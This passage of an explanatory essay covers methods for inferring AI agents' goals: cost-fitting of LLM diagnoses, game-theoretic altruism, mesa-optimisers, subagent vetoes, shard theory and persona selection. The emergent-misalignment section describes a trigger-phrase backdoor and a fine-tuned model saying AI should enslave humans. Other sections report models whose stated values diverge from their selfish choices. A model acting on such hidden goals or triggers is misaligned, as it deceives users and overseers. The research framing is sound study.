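where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferral 0.5. When the probability of illness is $p = 0.1$, the expected loss is 0.9 for diagnosing the illness, 0.4 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the best decision is to rule it out. At $p = 0.3$ it is best to defer, and at $p = 0.6$ to diagnose. If a model made these decisions but said that a missed illness has a loss of 20, its stated preferences would differ from those behind its decisions, because with a loss of 20 it should have deferred at $p = 0.1$.

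Yamin and colleagues used a softmax rule to estimate the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked each model to state the costs it would use. The table shows how often the model's decisions matched the best action under each set of costs, across four diagnostic problems.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for a given case | Costs fitted to decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's own estimate of $p$ in the prompt |
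|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because they were derived from the decisions they have to match. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a near-zero cost of deferral can reproduce with little information about the other costs. Llama's fitted costs matched only slightly more decisions than the costs it stated for a given case. The mismatch between stated costs and decisions is much larger for the other models, and the advantage from fitting is unlikely to explain the gap of over 50 percentage points for GPT-5 with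 minimal reasoning.

The last column is further evidence against a single stable utility function. Adding a model's own probability estimate to the prompt gives it no new information about the patient, so its decisions should not change if it was already combining that estimate with a fixed utility function. Instead, the models became more decisive, and the utility functions fitted to their decisions changed substantially. A utility function described the decisions fairly well within a single type of prompt, but a different one was needed after a small change to the prompt.

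Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their fitted costs in the right direction, but the fitted costs often fell short of the target or overshot it, and sometimes moved away from it. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each instruction would improve the decisions by assuming that the models would adopt the new costs exactly. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs fitted to the models' decisions after the instruction. So the fitted costs describe how an instruction affected a model, but the instruction doesn't reliably predict which costs the model will adopt.

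### From questions to games

Decisions that unfold over several steps raise a difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, since a poor decision may reflect either an unusual goal or bad planning. A player who takes too much from a shared fishery may be selfish, or may not have thought about next year. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once. Leaving out a constant scale factor, their utility function is

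$$U = \theta_m\,[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y] - \theta_{eq}\,|X - Y| + \theta_{env}\,E,$$

where $X$ is the player's own earnings, $Y$ the partner's earnings and $E$ the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_a$ measures altruism. It runs from 0 for a player who cares only about their own earnings to 1 for one who cares only about the partner's.

Five more parameters describe how the player turns these preferences into actions: how strongly it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the better action, how much it tends to repeat itself, and how often it acts at random. The method assumes that players plan well unless their choices indicate otherwise. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is one reason the data can separate preferences from planning errors at all.

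Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In one they could contribute to a common fund, in another they had to contribute enough to avoid a collective loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource. The models also answered 15 sets of questions that measure generosity, dislike of inequality and concern for the environment. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five.

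All three models' answers implied that they cared about equally for their own earnings and the partner's, but their choices in the games implied altruism close to zero and generally less weight on the environment. This difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a token paid into the common fund costs the player 0.4 overall and gives the partner 0.8. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, contributing is worthwhile if $-0.4(1-\theta_a) + 0.8\,\theta_a$ is positive, which requires an altruism weight $\theta_a$ above one third. A player with a weight of 0.5 should therefore contribute everything, while one with a weight of 0 should contribute nothing.

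Poor planning cannot explain the difference. Abels and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the final round of each game, when there is no future to plan for, and all three models still earned more for themselves in every game than their questionnaire answers predicted. When the models were told what to value, their priorities broadly followed those instructions in both settings, so they could express other preferences in the games.

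Estimates from one game did help predict the models' choices in the others. This suggests that something about how the models decide is stable, though not necessarily their values. The researchers carried over the planning parameters as well as the preferences, so habits such as repeating the last move may explain part of the predictive success. The three models are also much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Even so, the study gives clear reason not to use a questionnaire to predict how a model will act when its own gains are at stake.

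### Working for a preferred outcome

In all these studies, the model chooses from a given set of options. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preferred outcome can also act as an incentive. They gave their seven models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and another named one from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing the promises.

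They collected 8,400 such pairs. They also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the tasks and judges could detect any difference in quality.

| Comparison | Share won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "you are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
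| harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome did not produce significantly better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the plea for effort did in 25. The interval is consistent with a small average effect, but an effect that raised the share to 55% would lie well outside it. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality either. An offer to save 1,000 human lives led to no better work than a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

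Some elicited preferences predict behaviour beyond the questions used to elicit them. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026) that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice on donations closely resembles the original questions, since both require the model to judge which of several causes is better. Refusals are stronger evidence that preferences guide behaviour, because the preference then changes whether the model does the task at all.

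### No motive, or no effect on effort?

Elicited utilities might describe how a model answers questions about outcomes without motivating it to act. Zhou and Ackerman lean towards this view, arguing that the method does not find desires of the kind that move animals, and that preferences which look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Behaviour showed no trend with the size of the utility, which supports their view because even a weak motive should have more effect when more is at stake. The difference between questionnaires and games also supports it, since it suggests that a model's stated preferences about outcomes can have little influence on what it does when it has to give something up.

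But a preference can guide choices without affecting the quality of work. A surgeon may care a great deal about which charity receives a donation without operating any better for its sake. A language model's training does little to connect its preferences to the quality of its answers, because the scores it received presumably depended on the answer and not on what a sponsor would do afterwards. The findings on donations and refusals fit this account better than they fit a complete absence of motive. They are also enough for an unintended ranking to matter in practice. A model that values some nationalities above others could do harm by giving biased advice, even if it writes equally good essays for everyone.

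The models might also have been trying their hardest already, in which case no prize could have improved their work. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by comparing texts written for a preferred outcome with texts written under the ordinary prompt. The texts written for a preferred outcome won only 48.6% of the time, whereas texts written after a plea for effort had easily beaten the ordinary ones. The models could therefore have written texts that the judges liked better, but the preferred outcome did not lead them to do so. They may still have been making a full effort at the task as they understood it. The plea made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, with a higher share of rare words, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. A model that was already doing its best at an ordinary essay could have read the plea as a request for a more elaborate one.

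Models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. A promised outcome can thus affect the quality of the work, which counts against the idea that effort never expresses a preference. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them. Words associated with harm may trigger a partial refusal, as a wall triggered a high value in the CoinRun critic, even if the model has no view about what the money would do. The harmful outcomes also show only that quality can fall, not that it can rise for outcomes a model prefers. A model that always works at full effort unless the result would be bad would write worse texts for harmful outcomes, but equally good texts for most high- and low-ranked outcomes in the main experiment, since most of the low-ranked ones were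 still good, such as saving a smaller number of lives.

A model's beliefs matter here as much as Sam's did in the wasabi example. A model that believes the competition is invented, or that its entry will not affect who wins, has no reason to work harder, however much it values the prize. The prompts made a not very credible offer, in which a sponsor would fund the rescue of a thousand people in return for the best essay.

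A better test of motive would let the model choose between two tasks, attach the preferred outcome to the longer or less pleasant one, and make the consequences real. Experimenters could then apply the logic of outcome devaluation by telling the model that the preferred outcome has already been fully funded. If the model still chose that task, it would be responding to the description of the outcome rather than to what its choice could achieve.

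## Describing agents without a single utility function

A single utility function fits some agents badly. The maze agent sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese, and the costs that best explained a language model's diagnoses changed with its prompt. These mismatches might be noise, or the agents might work in some other way. Researchers have proposed several alternatives: an internal objective that differs from the reward, several utility functions at once, valuations that depend on the situation, and, in language models, a choice among characters.

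### An objective inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through a network's possible weights. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

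Training could also produce a network that does its own searching. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The training process chooses between networks using the *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever goal the network acquired that worked well in training.

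A single utility function may describe a mesa-optimiser very well without matching the reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. Suppose the doors are now blue, and red objects lie elsewhere. Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, lists three possible results. The agent could go to the blue doors, fail and walk into walls, or competently find the red objects. Since the policy is frozen, any difference between such agents must lie in their policies.

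Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, by a construction like Shah's. Saying that a network has a mesa-objective is a stronger claim, because it concerns how the network computes its actions, and it allows more predictions. If a wall blocks every familiar kind of route, an agent that searches for ways to reach red objects should find a new one, while an agent with a habit of walking towards red patches may get stuck.

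A single internal objective is hard to find in a trained system. Mikulik, who used "utility" loosely for whatever a system pursues, wrote that researchers had no good way to make the idea of an internal goal precise. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Finding a part of the network that scores states is also not enough to identify the system's objective. The CoinRun critic scored states, but the trained actor did not use its scores.

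A reader's comment on Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) suggests a way to measure how capable an agent remains after a distribution shift, whatever goal it pursues. We infer a reward from the agent's behaviour in the new environment, train another agent on that reward until it does equally well, and count the training steps. Matching an agent that walks into walls should take few steps, while matching one that skilfully seeks red objects should take many. But many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the count depends on which one we choose. A reward for copying each of the original agent's moves would be much easier to learn from than a single reward at the end of the maze.

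### Planning in Sokoban agents

Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban provide evidence that ordinary training can produce an internal search. The player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without a planner or a model of the game.

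The researchers trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a plan. When they edited the plan inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, and this ability appeared in training at about the same time as the plans. Its learned method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

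In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar network. They found that the strength of the activity representing each part of a plan worked like a value, determining which of two competing routes survived and when the network abandoned a route. However, each layer had its own version of the plan and its own values, and the network handled each box separately instead of representing the whole board as one state.

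These results make mesa-optimisers more plausible, since a model-free algorithm produced something close to search. They are much weaker evidence for an objective that differs from the reward. Training rewarded putting boxes on targets, and the agent's plans did exactly that, so the studies did not separate the objective from the reward. We could separate them by training an agent on levels where every target is red, then moving the colour elsewhere and checking where its plans put the boxes. The values were also spread across layers, which suggests that an agent can search without keeping its objective in one place where we could read or edit it.

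### Several utilities and a veto

An agent might instead have several utility functions and no fixed way to trade them off. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms but allowed an agent to have no preference between some lotteries. They proved that a set of utility functions $\mathcal{U}$ can represent such an agent, under a technical condition on the outcomes that any finite list meets:

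$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The agent likes $A$ at least as much as $B$ only if every function in the set gives $A$ at least as high an expected utility as $B$. If some functions give $A$ the higher expected utility and others give it to $B$, the agent has a preferential gap. If the set contains a single function, the result is ordinary expected utility. Dubra and colleagues also show that the set is unique in a precise sense, so we cannot choose it freely. We can, for example, add a weighted average of two members, but this doesn't change the agent's preferences, because whenever both members give $A$ at least as high an expected utility as $B$, their average does too.

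The theorem does not determine what the agent does when the functions disagree. In a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed treating the functions as a committee of *subagents*, each of which can veto a change, so the agent keeps what it has unless every subagent gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), in which Wentworth revises his view, gives an example in which two people, David and John, share a pizza.

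| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
|---|---|---|
| cheese | 0 | 0 |
| mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David hold a cheese pizza, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. Both gain, so they accept. If the next offer is pepperoni, David's utility would fall from 3 to 2, so he vetoes it and they keep the anchovy. If the pepperoni is offered first, they accept it, and John then vetoes the anchovy because his utility would fall from 3 to 1. The pizza they end up with therefore depends on the order of the offers.

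We cannot fix this by giving equal utilities to any two toppings the pair has no preference between. Mushroom would then equal anchovy, and anchovy would equal pepperoni, yet the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The pair also can't be money-pumped. Each swap they accept raises both utilities, so no series of swaps can return them to a pizza they gave up.

If a trained agent worked like such a committee, it would tend to keep what it had whenever a new situation made its members disagree. To test this, we could give it a coin and offer to swap it for a gem plus a small bonus, then give it the gem and offer to swap it for the coin plus the same bonus. A single utility function over the objects and the bonus must favour at least one of these swaps, but a committee could refuse both. A general reluctance to swap would also explain two refusals, so we should check that the agent still accepts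 equally small improvements that no member opposes.

Wentworth's main real-world example was the financial market. Traders swap only when they expect to gain, and the market's later behaviour depends on how earlier trades distributed wealth among them. Markets show that committee-like systems exist, but they have separate traders by construction. We would need different evidence to show that a neural network contains anything similar.

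### Why a committee might merge

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that the members of a committee have a reason to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with a mushroom pizza or an anchovy pizza. They then get one offer to trade, for anchovy if they hold mushroom or for pepperoni if they hold anchovy. If they keep their vetoes, they refuse either offer, and their average utilities are 2 for David and 1.5 for John.

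Before they know which pizza they will hold, John and David could sign a contract in which John agrees to let anchovy replace mushroom and David agrees to let pepperoni replace anchovy. They would then end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time, which gives David an average of 2.5 and John an average of 2. The share of anchovy stays the same, while pepperoni replaces mushroom, which both wanted.

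This contract can fail if one offer is more common than the other. If they start with anchovy 80% of the time, David's average falls from 2.6 to 2.2. They can fix this by having David give up his veto at random, with probability 1/4. The share of anchovy then stays at 80%, and pepperoni replaces the 20% that was mushroom. David's average rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and John's rises from 1.2 to 1.4.

The essay concludes that a committee will tend to sign such contracts until it acts like an agent with one utility function. This would matter for safety, because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down. The argument assumes that the members share beliefs about future offers and can bind themselves in advance. It also assumes that they ignore future offers when they veto a swap but consider them when they sign the contract.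 The essay suggests that a designer or a training process could anticipate these offers in the members' place.

A merger is therefore most likely while training continues and its rewards penalise the committee's refusals. If the network's weights are frozen and it has no memory between episodes, the committee's members have no obvious way to make a binding agreement. If a conflict between them first appears after a distribution shift, the gap in the network's preferences could persist.

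### Valuations that depend on the situation

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* in 2022. In this theory, human values are *shards*, each of which influences a person's decisions when particular situations activate it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, illustrates how a shard might form. Seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. In similar situations later, the person feels drawn to the friend's company.

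Several shards can be active at once, and the agent's decision depends on their combined strength. Suppose cheese attracts an agent with a strength of 3 when it is nearby and 1 when it is far away, while the corner always attracts it with a strength of 2. The agent will go to nearby cheese but pass up distant cheese. After a distribution shift, its choice depends on which shards the new situation activates, so predicting that choice requires knowing which features of a situation matter as well as which goals the agent has.

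The best-known test of this idea on a trained agent is Mini and colleagues' study of a maze-solving network. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. A discounted utility for cheese should depend only on the number of steps, so cheese 14 steps away should have the same value whether it lies just behind a wall or across the maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The network might instead misjudge the length of the route when the cheese looks close, which would be an error in its beliefs.

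They also tried to change the strength of the attraction directly. They recorded the network's activity at one layer with the agent at the start of a maze, once with the cheese present and once without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from that layer's activity as the agent moved through the maze, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

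This looks like turning down a desire, but the arithmetic suggests another reading. At the start of the maze, subtracting the vector gives

$$\text{with cheese} - (\text{with cheese} - \text{without cheese}) = \text{without cheese}.$$

The later layers therefore receive exactly what they would have if there had been no cheese. More interestingly, the vector also worked elsewhere in the maze, and a vector from one maze could work in another. Mini and colleagues say that the edit often in effect stops the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, although we might have expected it to if the vector measured how much the agent wanted cheese.

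Adding a second vector, built from mazes in which the agent could reach a higher point in the top right, did make the agent more likely to head for that corner. Subtracting it had no effect. When the researchers added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both edits worked. This is reasonable evidence that the network contains at least two influences on the agent's direction that we can alter separately. It is weaker evidence that either is a value, because changing what an agent perceives can redirect it just as well.

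### Mice whose goals change over time

Researchers have fitted context-dependent goals to animal behaviour without measuring brain activity. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) used recordings of 20 mice that spent seven hours exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten were short of water and could drink at a port in one of the dead ends. The other ten had enough water beforehand, and their labyrinth had no port.

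Their model gives each location $s$ a reward that can change with time $t$:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s).$$

Each $u_k$ is a *goal map*, which assigns a fixed reward to every location. For example, a water map might give a high reward at the port and zero elsewhere. The weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the importance of that map at time $t$, and the model assumes that weights change slowly, as thirst and tiredness do. Specifying a separate reward for each of 127 locations at each of 100 times would take 12,700 numbers, but two maps and their weights take only 454.

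A fixed reward can miss changes in preference over time. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between the port and its home. Early in the night, the port has a weight of 3 and home has a weight of 1, and later the weights are reversed. If the mouse follows the softmax rule, it chooses the port 88% of the time early on and 12% later. The best fixed reward is the same for both places, which gives the port a 50% probability throughout. The average loss, measured as the negative log-probability of each choice, is 0.69 with the fixed reward and 0.37 with the changing weights.

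Ashwood and colleagues used held-out data to choose the number of maps and to compare their model with methods that fit a single fixed reward. The maps recovered for the thirsty mice centred on the water port and on home. In a simulation with two true maps, models with two and three maps scored equally well on held-out data, so the test can rule out a model that is too simple without determining the exact number of goals.

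Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, object that this method needs the recorded runs to be very similar or already sorted into groups. In their model, an animal switches between hidden modes, such as seeking water and going home, and each mode has its own reward function. The chance of switching depends on where the animal is. A mouse that has just drunk and is still near the port will probably turn to another goal, while one far from the port may have become thirsty again. The reward within each mode can also depend on the animal's last few locations. On two sets of animal recordings, this model did better than versions without history.

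Better prediction still doesn't show that the animal has goals. When each action leads to a definite new state, the version of the model without history reduces to an older model without rewards, in which an animal switches between patterns of movement. Ke and colleagues note that one of their two animal experiments meets this condition. The switches they found in that experiment could therefore be between habits rather than goals.

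Their method also illustrates the usual objection to context-dependent values. To handle history, Ke and colleagues expand the state to include the recent past, which turns a reward that depends on history into an ordinary reward on a larger set of states. We can do the same with thirst. If the weights depend on a context $c$, such as how thirsty the mouse is, then

$$U(s,c) = \sum_k \alpha_k(c)\,u_k(s)$$

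is a single utility function over locations and levels of thirst. The same trick turns the maze agent's shards into one function over destinations and distances.

Like other refined descriptions of outcomes, this one is useful only if we can specify the context before the test, for instance by measuring the mouse's thirst. Ashwood and colleagues instead fitted weights that depend on time. These weights predict other runs from the same point in the night, but not how a mouse would behave if we gave it water early.

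### Characters in language models

A language model first learns to predict text in the voices of many kinds of people and fictional characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. In this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give such an answer, and in a new situation the model does what it predicts the assistant would do.

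Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful character writes code with a hidden security flaw 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of flawed code raises the probability of the malicious character to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, both characters would probably have written it, and the probabilities would barely have changed.

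In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Training on flawed code that users had requested for a computer security class did not have this effect. When the training code was flawed only in examples with a trigger phrase, the model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present.

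A habit of writing flawed code would not explain the model's remarks about enslaving humans, and it should have formed in the classroom version too. Learning to act as a certain character explains both results. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) add evidence from inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found patterns of activity that seemed to correspond to characters, including a "toxic" one, and could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening these patterns.

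About 80% of the answers in the main experiment were not misaligned, so the training did not simply replace one character with another. Much of the same behaviour might also come from a general tendency to give harmful answers rather than from a character. We could separate these explanations by training a model on one harmless quirk of a recognisable character and testing whether the character's other harmless quirks appear.

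Even if the description is right, we still don't know whether a character has one utility function. An assistant character might have consistent preferences, or it might be as inconsistent as the people whose writing it draws on. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the character accounts for everything the model does, or whether the network has aims that the character does not share. The models studied by Abels and colleagues were generous in questionnaires and selfish in games, perhaps because each setting evoked a different character. But we would need to identify the characters independently of these results. Otherwise, we could explain any surprising answer by inventing a new character.

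### Telling the descriptions apart

Some observations would favour one description over the others, though each has a rival explanation that further tests would need to exclude.

| Observation | Description it favours | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds an unfamiliar route to the same object when the usual one is blocked | search with an internal objective | habits general enough to cover the new route |
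| The agent keeps whichever of two objects it gets first, but accepts small improvements to it | several utilities with vetoes | it has learned to distrust swaps between different objects |
| A cue that does not affect the outcome changes which object the agent pursues | valuations that the situation activates | the cue changes what the agent believes |
| Training on one trait brings out unrelated traits of the same kind of person | selection among characters | one broad tendency behind all the traits |

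The descriptions can also be true together. The Sokoban agents show that a network can plan without one central store of values, and such a network could plan using whichever valuation the situation activates. It would find clever routes to cheese when cheese was nearby and to the corner at other times. Its skill at finding routes would therefore not show that it had a single objective.

Situation-dependent valuations are harder to distinguish from a single utility function that takes the situation as an input. One difference is how the agent prepares for future situations. Suppose a mouse is not thirsty now but will be in an hour, and a signal indicates that the water port is about to close. If the mouse has a utility function that counts future thirst as bad, it has a reason to drink now. If thirst only activates an attraction to water, the mouse has no such reason until it becomes thirsty,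 after the port has closed.

If the mouse drank early, that would therefore be evidence for the single function. Not drinking early would not rule the function out, because the mouse might have failed to foresee its thirst. The mouse would also need to learn what the signal means on days when it never became thirsty afterwards. Otherwise, training could have given it a habit of drinking whenever the signal came.
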